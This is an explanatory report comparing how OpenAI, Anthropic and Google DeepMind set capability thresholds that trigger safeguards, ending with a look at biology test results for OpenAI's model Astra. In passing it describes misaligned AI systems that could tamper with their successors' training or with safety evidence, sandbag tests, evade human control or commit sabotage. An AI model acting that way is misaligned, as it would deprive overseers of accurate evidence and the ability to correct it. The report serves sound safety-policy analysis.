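# How capability thresholds in frontier labs' risk frameworks trigger deployment and training safeguards

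## What the risk frameworks are and how a threshold works

A risk framework is a document that sets out how an AI company will test its most capable models for severe dangers and what protections it will add if it finds them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has a Frontier Safety Framework. The companies wrote these documents voluntarily, but California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require similar documents from large developers.

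The frameworks address extreme harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Large-scale cyberattacks and help with biological weapons can qualify. Political persuasion, which OpenAI tracked in the first version, does not qualify, and the company now handles it outside the framework.

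In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "critical", and the company had written down beforehand what its obligations to the public would be if a model reached that level.

### The if-then commitment

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such frameworks as "typically structured as if-then commitments". *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives the formula: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. X is the capability threshold. To use the rule, a company must also name a step Z that it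 may not take until Y is ready, such as releasing the model to the public, letting staff use it, or training it further.

The primer's detailed example is the risk that a model could serve as the expert adviser a would-be terrorist lacks. Few people know how to make a biological or chemical weapon, and even fewer want to, but a good enough model would make the knowledge available to anyone with an account. A model therefore crosses the threshold if it can interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The primer suggests that "substantial" means more than 10 percent, and uses the example of someone with a college education, no relevant experience, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A looser wording, such as "can help with weapons", would be too broad, because even a chemistry textbook would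 meet it.

A direct test would give a group of such people basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group that has only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can run that experiment, but testers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread between people. This is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play a future model over a chat channel, see where the advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into automated questions. The cheapest approach, and the usual one in 2024, is to ask the model biology and chemistry questions that are deliberately easier than the real task.

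A model that fails easy tests is very unlikely to be a competent weapons adviser, but passing them doesn't show that it is one. Testers will underrate a model if they use poor prompts and give it no tools, which is why the frameworks discuss elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do. They will overrate it if the answers were in its training data. The primer addresses some of this uncertainty with a buffer, which means the developer acts when tests suggest that the model is near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

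The developer may deploy a model that crosses the threshold only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice. It might train the model to refuse, monitor requests, or try to remove the knowledge. It might then hire a "red team" to try to break these defences, and accept them only if the team fails. It must also guard the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone with a copy can strip out the refusal training. A developer that can do neither should not deploy the model, or even store it. In practice, that probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

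OpenAI's rule for biology is similar. A model reaches the threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to releasing the weapon. A model that reaches the threshold needs both security controls and safeguards against misuse before OpenAI makes it available to customers.

Committing to safeguards in advance has political appeal. People who expect dangerous models soon get safeguards soon, while people who think the danger is remote have agreed to little more than paying for tests. It also has a practical benefit, since safeguards take time to build and a stated threshold gives the builders a deadline. Anthropic (2026) credits its own policy with this effect. To meet its standard for chemical and biological risks, the company developed classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs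 and outputs, and it activated the full set of protections in May 2025. The protections do exist, though the credit given to the policy is Anthropic's own assessment.

### Three stages and two routes to harm

Rules can apply to a model at three stages. During training and testing, the model is an object of research. In internal deployment, the company's own staff use it for real work, such as writing code or running experiments. External deployment is release to customers or the public. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also singles out "high-risk" internal deployment, such as when staff use a model to build security infrastructure or automate machine-learning research.

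Which stage matters depends on how the harm would come about. People could misuse the model, either by getting its help for malicious purposes or by stealing the weights and running it without restrictions. The model could also take harmful actions that nobody authorised, and researchers call a model that tends to do this misaligned. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that do much of the work inside an AI company. These systems could manipulate how the company trains their successors and tamper with the evidence it uses to judge whether they are safe.

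Outsiders can't misuse a model without access to it, so refusals and user monitoring can wait until release. Theft is possible as soon as the weights are worth stealing, and a misaligned model can do harm before release if it has access to the company's systems. Google DeepMind's rules follow this logic fairly closely. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, the company requires deployment safeguards only for external release. When a model reaches a threshold for automated AI research, the company also requires them for high-risk internal use. It doesn't require them for further development in either case, but it expects adequate security around the weights throughout.

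Leaving internal use out of the misuse rules assumes that the company's own staff won't misuse its models. Google DeepMind argues that background checks and access restrictions address that risk well enough for now. For models that can automate AI research, however, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt controls strong enough to restrain malicious insiders, including the chief executive. It does not commit to meeting that standard alone.

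OpenAI instead bases its main distinction on how dangerous the capability is. A model that reaches the lower tier, High, needs safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches the upper tier, Critical, needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

### From one policy to twelve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September of that year, with "AI Safety Levels" loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a "beta" Preparedness Framework, which set separate limits for release and for further development. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below after safeguards, but it could continue developing one that scored "high". Google DeepMind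 (2024) published the first version of its framework on 17 May 2024.

That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they would stay within them. They also committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risk below the threshold. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to the latest edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

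Anthropic had hoped to start a "race to the top", and it believes OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks because it went first. The dates are consistent with this, but METR was also promoting the idea across the field, and governments were asking for thresholds by the spring of 2024, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic's example contributed.

The frameworks also keep changing, so any statement about what one requires needs a date. OpenAI cut its four levels to two in April 2025. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to separate what it will do by itself from what it thinks the industry should do, and the July 2026 version is the ninth.

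### What the documents share

METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve frameworks. The last column here follows from its lists.

| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Absent from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
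| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation in testing | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 | none |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | none |

Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates. Every company promises some accountability and some process for revision, which are easy to promise. Full elicitation is the rarest element, and without it a reassuring test result is much weaker evidence of safety. The dangers that appear most often in the frameworks are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

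The table records only whether an element is present, not how strong it is. It also predates Anthropic's rewrite, so METR's entry for Anthropic describes a policy that the company has since replaced. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, gives a more recent and harsher assessment in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index credits five companies, including the three main ones in this report, with fuller frameworks than before, but finds that these have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority over decisions.

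### Why capability is the trigger

Computing power would be a simpler trigger than capability, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do. A developer can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and can estimate the number before training starts. The European Union's AI Act uses such a count, and treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. But better data and better designs raise capability without extra computing power, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. OpenAI gave a similar reason for revising its tests in 2025, saying that advances in reasoning had produced new abilities with less training than before.

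Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend computing power as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Companies have used it similarly to decide when to test. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new evaluations whenever "effective compute", which also accounts for more efficient algorithms, had more than doubled. The results determined what the company had to do next.

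Koessler and colleagues recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then working back to the capability at which a model would exceed it, and making decisions mainly on capability. They think a direct limit on risk would be more principled than a capability threshold. Under American aviation guidance, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An equivalent for AI might cap the increase in the likelihood that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage. But no one can yet estimate such probabilities reliably, and a company under pressure to launch would have every reason to underestimate them.

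Companies have mostly not followed the first part of that advice. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found no clear limits on acceptable risk. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that the frameworks often still did not explicitly link capabilities to their potential real-world impact. A capability threshold therefore stands in for a judgement about risk that the company may never have stated, and outsiders have little way to tell whether the threshold is set at the right level.

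The remaining option is to wait for observed harm, which is sensible for some problems. The Carnegie primer concedes that harms which build up through many small incidents may be better handled by noticing and reacting. The frameworks are for harms whose first instance could be catastrophic. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting harm would be new and either immediate or irremediable, and it notes that safeguards may have to guard against "harms that have never been realized". Such harms have no accident record to learn from, and a company that began building defences after the first attack would be too late to protect its victims.

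Even so, some thresholds no longer depend on capability alone. Anthropic now labels the relevant column of its policy "Capability or usage threshold", and one entry depends partly on how heavily people rely on AI systems and how much those systems can reach. Google DeepMind counts its first threshold for AI research as met only once a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" substantially beyond historical rates. In this area, the company can look at its own progress as well as test scores. It justifies trusting that evidence by saying it does not expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does.

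## How the labs define capability tiers

To define a capability tier, a company chooses a kind of severe harm, describes how a person or a model could cause it, and identifies the step that stops most attempts today. It then sets the threshold at the point where a model would remove that obstacle. Google DeepMind follows roughly this procedure for its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). It analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, and sets each level at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one of them.

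Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, for example, concerns the risk that a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The team could do much of the work itself, but it would still need one of the world's top specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds, to design a new agent, check that it works and find a way to spread it. A model crosses the threshold when the team could use it in place of that specialist from start to finish.

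Definitions based on how much a model helps need a baseline for comparison. For biology, OpenAI measures how much a model adds to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds use a world without generative AI. If a company compared each model with the previous one instead of a fixed baseline, small improvements could add up to a very dangerous model without any single step looking significant.

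### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI first decides whether a capability deserves thresholds at all. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework. The risk must be:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
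3. Severe: the harm could reach the framework's bar, such as thousands of deaths.
4. Net new: with the tools of about 2021, the same kind of attacker could not have caused the same harm at that scale or cost.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to prevent it from unfolding.

OpenAI currently applies thresholds to three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), oversees the framework and approves the account of how each category could lead to harm.

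Five more capabilities are listed for further research and have no thresholds. They are acting for long periods without direction, deliberately underperforming in tests, surviving and replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. Some are hard to measure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Others, such as underperforming in tests, may do no direct harm but could make the company's other protections unreliable.

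*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review of the document, objects that the criteria limit the framework to specific, named and measurable dangers. The objection is fair, because a danger that OpenAI has not thought of, or cannot yet test for, has no threshold. The research list only partly addresses this. For example, OpenAI must show that its safeguards would withstand any ability or tendency it has found in a model to undermine them, but only if the model reaches High or Critical in a tracked category.

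### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* broadly distinguishes High capabilities, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capabilities, which could open unprecedented routes to it.

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI rates a model High if it can help novices, defined as people with a basic relevant technical background, to create known threats. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US public health authorities' most serious class. It is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of engineering or synthesising a biological threat without human involvement. OpenAI uses biological tests as the indicator for chemistry too, because it considers biological weapons potentially more severe.

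In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

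AI self-improvement is different because no attacker is involved. A model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI's "leading indicator" of this is an AI agent better than human research scientists. Its "lagging indicator" is a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024. That pace would have to continue for several months.

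OpenAI cut its levels to two, dropping Low and Medium, because it wanted each level to correspond to a specific obligation. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that the lower levels did little in practice, since every competent model was already at least Medium and everyone agreed that Medium models could be released. But it argues that they gave people a scale for comparing models. Without them, a model just below High and one far below it fall into the same unnamed band.

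OpenAI's legal document does have a lower tier. It sorts models into three tiers, and for biology and cybersecurity it defines Tiers 2 and 3 in nearly the same words as High and Critical. Yet it covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If OpenAI had derived each threshold strictly from the size of the harm, this lower bar should have produced different thresholds. The near-identical wording suggests that the definitions describe types of ability and are only loosely tied to a particular death toll.

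These definitions may change. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite of the framework was under way and that most of the document dates to 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the Critical cyber threshold to classify its model Astra.

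### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

A model reaches Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level (CCL) for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons when it gives people with low to medium resources enough "uplift", or added ability, to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm combines the likelihood of an attack with the damage it would do, so a model could reach the level by making attacks more likely, more destructive, or both. The framework in force, version 3.1 of April 2026, gives no figure for "severe" and does not spell out the "reference scenarios" in which Google DeepMind measures the uplift. Despite their name, CCLs are not equivalent to OpenAI's Critical tier, and the CBRN level is closer to OpenAI's High tier because it concerns people with low to medium resources.

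Similarly, a model reaches the cyber CCL when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. A third misuse level, which Google DeepMind calls exploratory, covers models that can manipulate people by systematically and substantially changing their beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have no manipulation threshold, although OpenAI's legal document lists manipulation as a risk.

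There are two CCLs for AI research. The lower one requires evidence that a model has already sped up AI progress substantially. A model reaches the higher one if it could do everything that "any team of researchers at Google" does to make AI more capable, at roughly comparable cost. "Any" is ambiguous. It could mean that the model can replace at least one such team, or that it can replace whichever team the company picks, which is far more demanding.

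Google DeepMind has recently moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI by adding lower tiers. Google DeepMind (2025) said its September 2025 revision of the framework sharpened the CCLs to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. In April 2026, the company added "Tracked Capability Levels" below the CCLs for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons, and the other covers a model's awareness of its own situation and its ability to evade basic oversight. A model reaches the second level once the company "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control, so the definition depends partly on the company's own uncertainty.

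### Anthropic's thresholds and AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are sets of safeguards. In its first policy, Anthropic also used the term for models, as in "an ASL-2 model", but in October 2024 it restricted the term to safeguards. Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from May 2025, divides each level into a deployment standard, which governs how people can use a model, and a security standard, which protects the model from theft. Anthropic said that ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic attackers, ASL-3 security should stop non-state attackers, and ASL-4 security should stop states. ASL-3 deployment measures should withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Version 2.2 left the details of ASL-4 for a future update.

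The capability thresholds determined which protections a model needed. Version 2.2 had four:

- CBRN-3: the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them.
- CBRN-4: the model can substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state.
- AI R&D-4: the model can fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely.
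- AI R&D-5: the model can dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the growth in training power from more computing and better methods.

The number in a threshold's name does not always match the safety level it requires. AI R&D-4, for example, called for ASL-3 security and a written argument that Anthropic had dealt with the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic had already dropped a plan to define the tests for each level one level ahead, arguing that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

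Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks but committed to keep assessing the risk. It said it could not yet tell where the threshold should be or what it should require, partly because the same skills might help defenders.

Since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, the ASLs describe only the protections it maintains for existing models. For future capabilities, the policy describes the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make, because Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid.

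Version 3.4, from July 2026, has four thresholds. The known-weapons threshold keeps most of CBRN-3's wording but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. The novel-weapons threshold replaces CBRN-4 and changes the user from a state programme to a well-resourced team. A new threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting and catastrophic consequences. Anthropic previously handled this danger under AI R&D-4, which focused mainly on sabotage inside the company.

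The fourth threshold, for automated research, is the most precise. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic will also count the threshold as met if AI progress reaches double its normal rate, the automation of research is a plausible main cause, and further acceleration seems likely. For example, suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together increase effective scale ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would mean making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

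Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision addressed a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so overall progress stays constant. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might simply continue. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### The definitions side by side

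The table shortens the definitions. The two Anthropic columns show what changed between version 2.2 and version 3.4.

| Area | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons within reach of more people | High: novices can create known biological or chemical threats | CBRN uplift level 1: people with low to medium resources gain enough ability to add severe expected harm | CBRN-3: significant help for people with basic technical training | Similar to CBRN-3, for chemical and biological weapons only |
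| New or more advanced weapons | Critical: an expert can develop a new threat, or the model completes the whole process alone | No separate level | CBRN-4: substantial help for a moderately resourced state programme | The model replaces a scarce, world-leading specialist |
| Cyberattacks | High: removes limits on the scale of attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems alone, or devises and executes new attacks | Cyber uplift level 1: enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | No threshold, continued assessment | No threshold |
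| AI research, lower level | High: like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Acceleration level 1: use of the model has substantially sped up AI progress | AI R&D-4: automates an entry-level remote researcher | No lower level |
| AI research, upper level | Critical: superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Automation level 1: automates any Google team working on AI capabilities | AI R&D-5: dramatically accelerates effective scaling | Replaces all research staff, or doubles the rate of progress through automation |
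| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Level 1, exploratory | No threshold | No threshold |
| Evading human control | Research list only | Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness | No separate threshold | Systems with sensitive access that could plausibly commit catastrophic sabotage |

The three companies agree most closely on weapons, where all are concerned that a model could help someone with modest skills or resources overcome the technical barriers to making them. They differ more on AI research. OpenAI's lagging indicator requires AI progress at roughly five times the 2024 pace, Anthropic's definition requires twice the normal pace, and Google DeepMind gives no number. The companies measure progress differently, so the comparison is rough, but a company whose pace of progress had tripled because of AI could meet Anthropic's definition and fall well short of OpenAI's lagging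 indicator.

### What the Critical cyber definition leaves open

OpenAI's definition of its Critical cyber threshold leaves much to the judgment of the people applying it. The first of its alternative criteria covers a model equipped with tools that can develop "functional zero-day exploits", which are working attacks through flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. "Functional" is at least a clear requirement, since an exploit either works or doesn't. The model must be able to do this for flaws of all severity levels, in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and "without human intervention".

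OpenAI does not say whether "many" means five systems or fifty, or whether several versions of one operating system count once or several times. It also does not give a success rate, although a model that breaks into ten of the twelve systems it tries is much more dangerous than one that breaks into ten of a thousand.

The framework does not define "hardened" either. The High definition refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and the Critical definition to "hardened" ones, so OpenAI presumably means a stronger standard at the upper tier. A fully updated web browser and a power station's control system are both well defended, but in very different ways. The phrase "real-world critical systems" excludes practice targets built to be broken, but it doesn't settle whether widely used ordinary software counts as critical when many important systems depend on it.

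These words can determine a model's tier because the High tier already includes automated discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Suppose a model finds unknown flaws in two well-defended systems and exploits them by itself. The model is High unless two counts as "many", in which case it is Critical and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

"Without human intervention" is even harder to define. In a test, people usually choose the target, supply the tools and start the run. They may also restart the model when it gets stuck, or check whether its exploit works. On the strictest reading, any help after the start would disqualify the result. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) more loosely describes a model that works "without a person guiding each step", given "the right tools and access". A person could guide some of the steps and the model would still qualify.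 Here the looser reading was also the more cautious one, because it makes a model more likely to count as Critical. But the definition would allow OpenAI to choose the stricter reading for a later model.

The second alternative has similar gaps. A model qualifies if it can devise and carry out "novel strategies" against hardened targets from a "high level desired goal". Most attacks combine known techniques, and experts could disagree about when a new combination becomes a new strategy. OpenAI's legal document adds examples, such as campaigns the model directs itself and adaptation to strong defences. The document calls the cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", although the tier descriptions contain no measurements.

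*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, expresses moderate concern about the thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity. It notes that cybersecurity is the only category in which a threshold triggers safeguards against both misuse and a misaligned model. If OpenAI sets the cybersecurity threshold too high, both kinds of safeguards will be triggered too late.

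### Words, outcomes and scores

A company could avoid some of these disputes by stating a threshold as a test score. Anthropic tried to tie its first policy to tests specified in advance, but gave this up in October 2024. It said that preset tests could miss new risks or be too cautious for the actual danger. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that having the board approve them beforehand was impractical. At the same time, Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer between a model and the threshold, because the science of testing could not support such an exact figure.

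The change was smaller than it sounds. A participant in a discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* noted that the old policy neither specified any evaluation in full detail nor suggested that Anthropic would design the tests before training a model. Anthropic also kept a numerical checkpoint for some time. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could rule out both AI research thresholds if a model could not independently perform a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. A model that could perform them had not necessarily reached either threshold, but Anthropic needed to investigate further.

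Labs can also define thresholds by outcomes instead of abilities. Google DeepMind's acceleration level, OpenAI's lagging indicator and Anthropic's doubling of progress all depend on the pace of AI research. These measures are harder to dismiss than test scores because they concern real work, and they do not become too easy as models improve. Their main weakness is delay. OpenAI's indicator, for example, requires several months of very fast progress, during which the company could develop several new generations of models. Anthropic tries to avoid this by also counting a doubling it expects, but that again requires judgement. The cause of a speed-up is also hard to establish, since a company might have bought more chips or hired more people.

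OpenAI may now be moving back towards numerical thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December, describes a proposal for thresholds shared across the industry. Companies would decide whether a model had reached a threshold partly by measuring its perplexity, which is how well it predicts text. Perplexity is easy to compute, but it is a general measure and a poor guide to specific abilities, such as breaking into a power station. The proposal does not specify the exact threshold.

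The objection to such open-ended wording is that the company applying it has an interest in the result. A Critical rating can delay a valuable product, and the company that would bear the cost employs the people who decide what "many" means. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new lower levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

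Anthropic's argument that tests go out of date is a good reason not to write a benchmark score into a policy meant to last for years, but a weaker reason to leave ordinary words undefined. OpenAI could say roughly how many systems count as "many", or what help a tester may give, without naming any benchmark. It could also publish how it interprets the definition before testing each model, and change that interpretation for the next one. This would keep the policy flexible while making it harder to choose an interpretation after seeing the results.

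Even with better definitions, the company would still be judging itself. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Under Anthropic's own policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

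## How test results become a judgement about a tier

No company can directly test whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, so each tests something close to it and reasons from the result. The industry's own account, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, is explicitly a snapshot of methods that are still changing quickly.

A company usually reaches this judgement in six steps. It first describes a path to severe harm and identifies the required skill that most people lack, and these two steps also define the tier. It then finds or writes a test of that skill and decides, before running it, what score would be a warning sign. Experts review the results together with other evidence, and someone with authority decides whether the model has reached the tier.

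OpenAI's biology assessment considers how a novice might create a known biological threat. OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles is laboratory skill, especially the ability to work out why an experiment failed and the tacit knowledge that people gain by doing the work. It therefore tests whether models can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. This choice relies on a hypothesis about what stops attackers, and if the main obstacle is really obtaining materials or avoiding the police, a model could do very well on troubleshooting questions without making an attack much more likely.

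OpenAI calls the warning score an "indicative threshold". It sets one for each automated test and runs these tests on every model the framework covers. Staff send the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report containing the scores and anything that affects how to read them. The group can then decide whether the model has reached the tier, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outsiders.

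The group makes a "holistic judgment", and OpenAI gives it no formula for combining the scores, so it could discount a high score from a badly designed test. If no automated test crosses its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action.

### When companies test, and why a low score proves little

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, as well as internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. It tests a model again if an update makes the model unexpectedly stronger, or if it changes the terms of access, for example by publishing the weights or letting customers train the model further. If OpenAI expects a model to pose severe risks before release, it also tests a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training.

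Anthropic tests several such copies of each model. It bases its final judgement on the version it intends to release and the trend across earlier ones, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The company may skip the most laborious studies for models that do not advance the frontier.

OpenAI's testers try to draw out the most a model can do, a process called elicitation, aiming to match what a capable attacker could achieve. They use the model's most powerful settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available "scaffolds", the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, testers should also try training the model further, because outsiders could do the same.

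Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better prompt or scaffold, or let the model run longer. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence that a model can do a task than a low score is that it can't. A model might also underperform on purpose, and OpenAI doubts that it would reliably notice this.

Attackers face the same difficulty. Anthropic found that getting the most scientific help out of a model is hard and error-prone, even for researchers with substantial experience using models. A lower bound on what the model can do may still exceed what most attackers would get from it.

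### Astra and the High tier in biology

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, gives results for ten biology tests, four of which concern the High tier.

Each question in the virology test describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Each ProtocolQA Open-Ended question presents a commonly published laboratory procedure with a serious error added and describes the failed result. The model must give the correction. The tacit-knowledge test is multiple choice and covers things that people would know only if they had tried the procedure or knew someone who had. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves that were not available online, then wrote three questions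 about errors in each.

| Test | Questions | Human comparison | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
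| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 experts with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

For the tacit-knowledge test, the threshold is the score that experts would get if they voted on each question. For the other three, it is roughly the 80th percentile of individual experts, so a model that crosses it does better than about four in five of them. These panels are small. With twelve people, the 80th percentile depends on two or three scores, so a slightly different panel could have produced a noticeably different threshold. This probably doesn't matter for the virology test and TroubleshootingBench, where Astra's margins are large.

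The last column corrects for Astra's safety training. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests that could serve either peaceful or harmful purposes, and a refusal looks like a wrong answer even when the model could have answered correctly. OpenAI therefore calculates a second score that counts every refusal as a success. This overestimates the model's ability, since it would surely have got some of those questions wrong, but in a safety test it is better to overestimate ability than to underestimate it.

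The adjustment changes the outcome of the tacit-knowledge test. Astra answered the equivalent of 38 of the 60 questions correctly and needed 48. Counting its refusals as correct adds 16, which brings the total to 54. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks and tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out instead. Astra would then have scored 38 out of 44, or about 86 percent, which is still above the threshold. SecureBio's method also gives the same outcomes as OpenAI's on the other three tests, so OpenAI's more generous assumption did not decide any of the four results, unless the questions Astra refused were much harder than the rest.

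Refusals also make it harder to compare models. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and some of its reported scores rose sharply. OpenAI attributes most of that rise to its safety training rather than to a gain in ability.

Astra crossed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat it as High. But OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three tests Astra passed, because they may be saturated. A saturated test no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones, usually because they all score close to the maximum. OpenAI believes the tacit-knowledge test may have reached that point and TroubleshootingBench is approaching it. Even a score of 63 percent could be close to the maximum, because the highest achievable score can be well below 100 percent if some questions are ambiguous or have incorrect answer keys.

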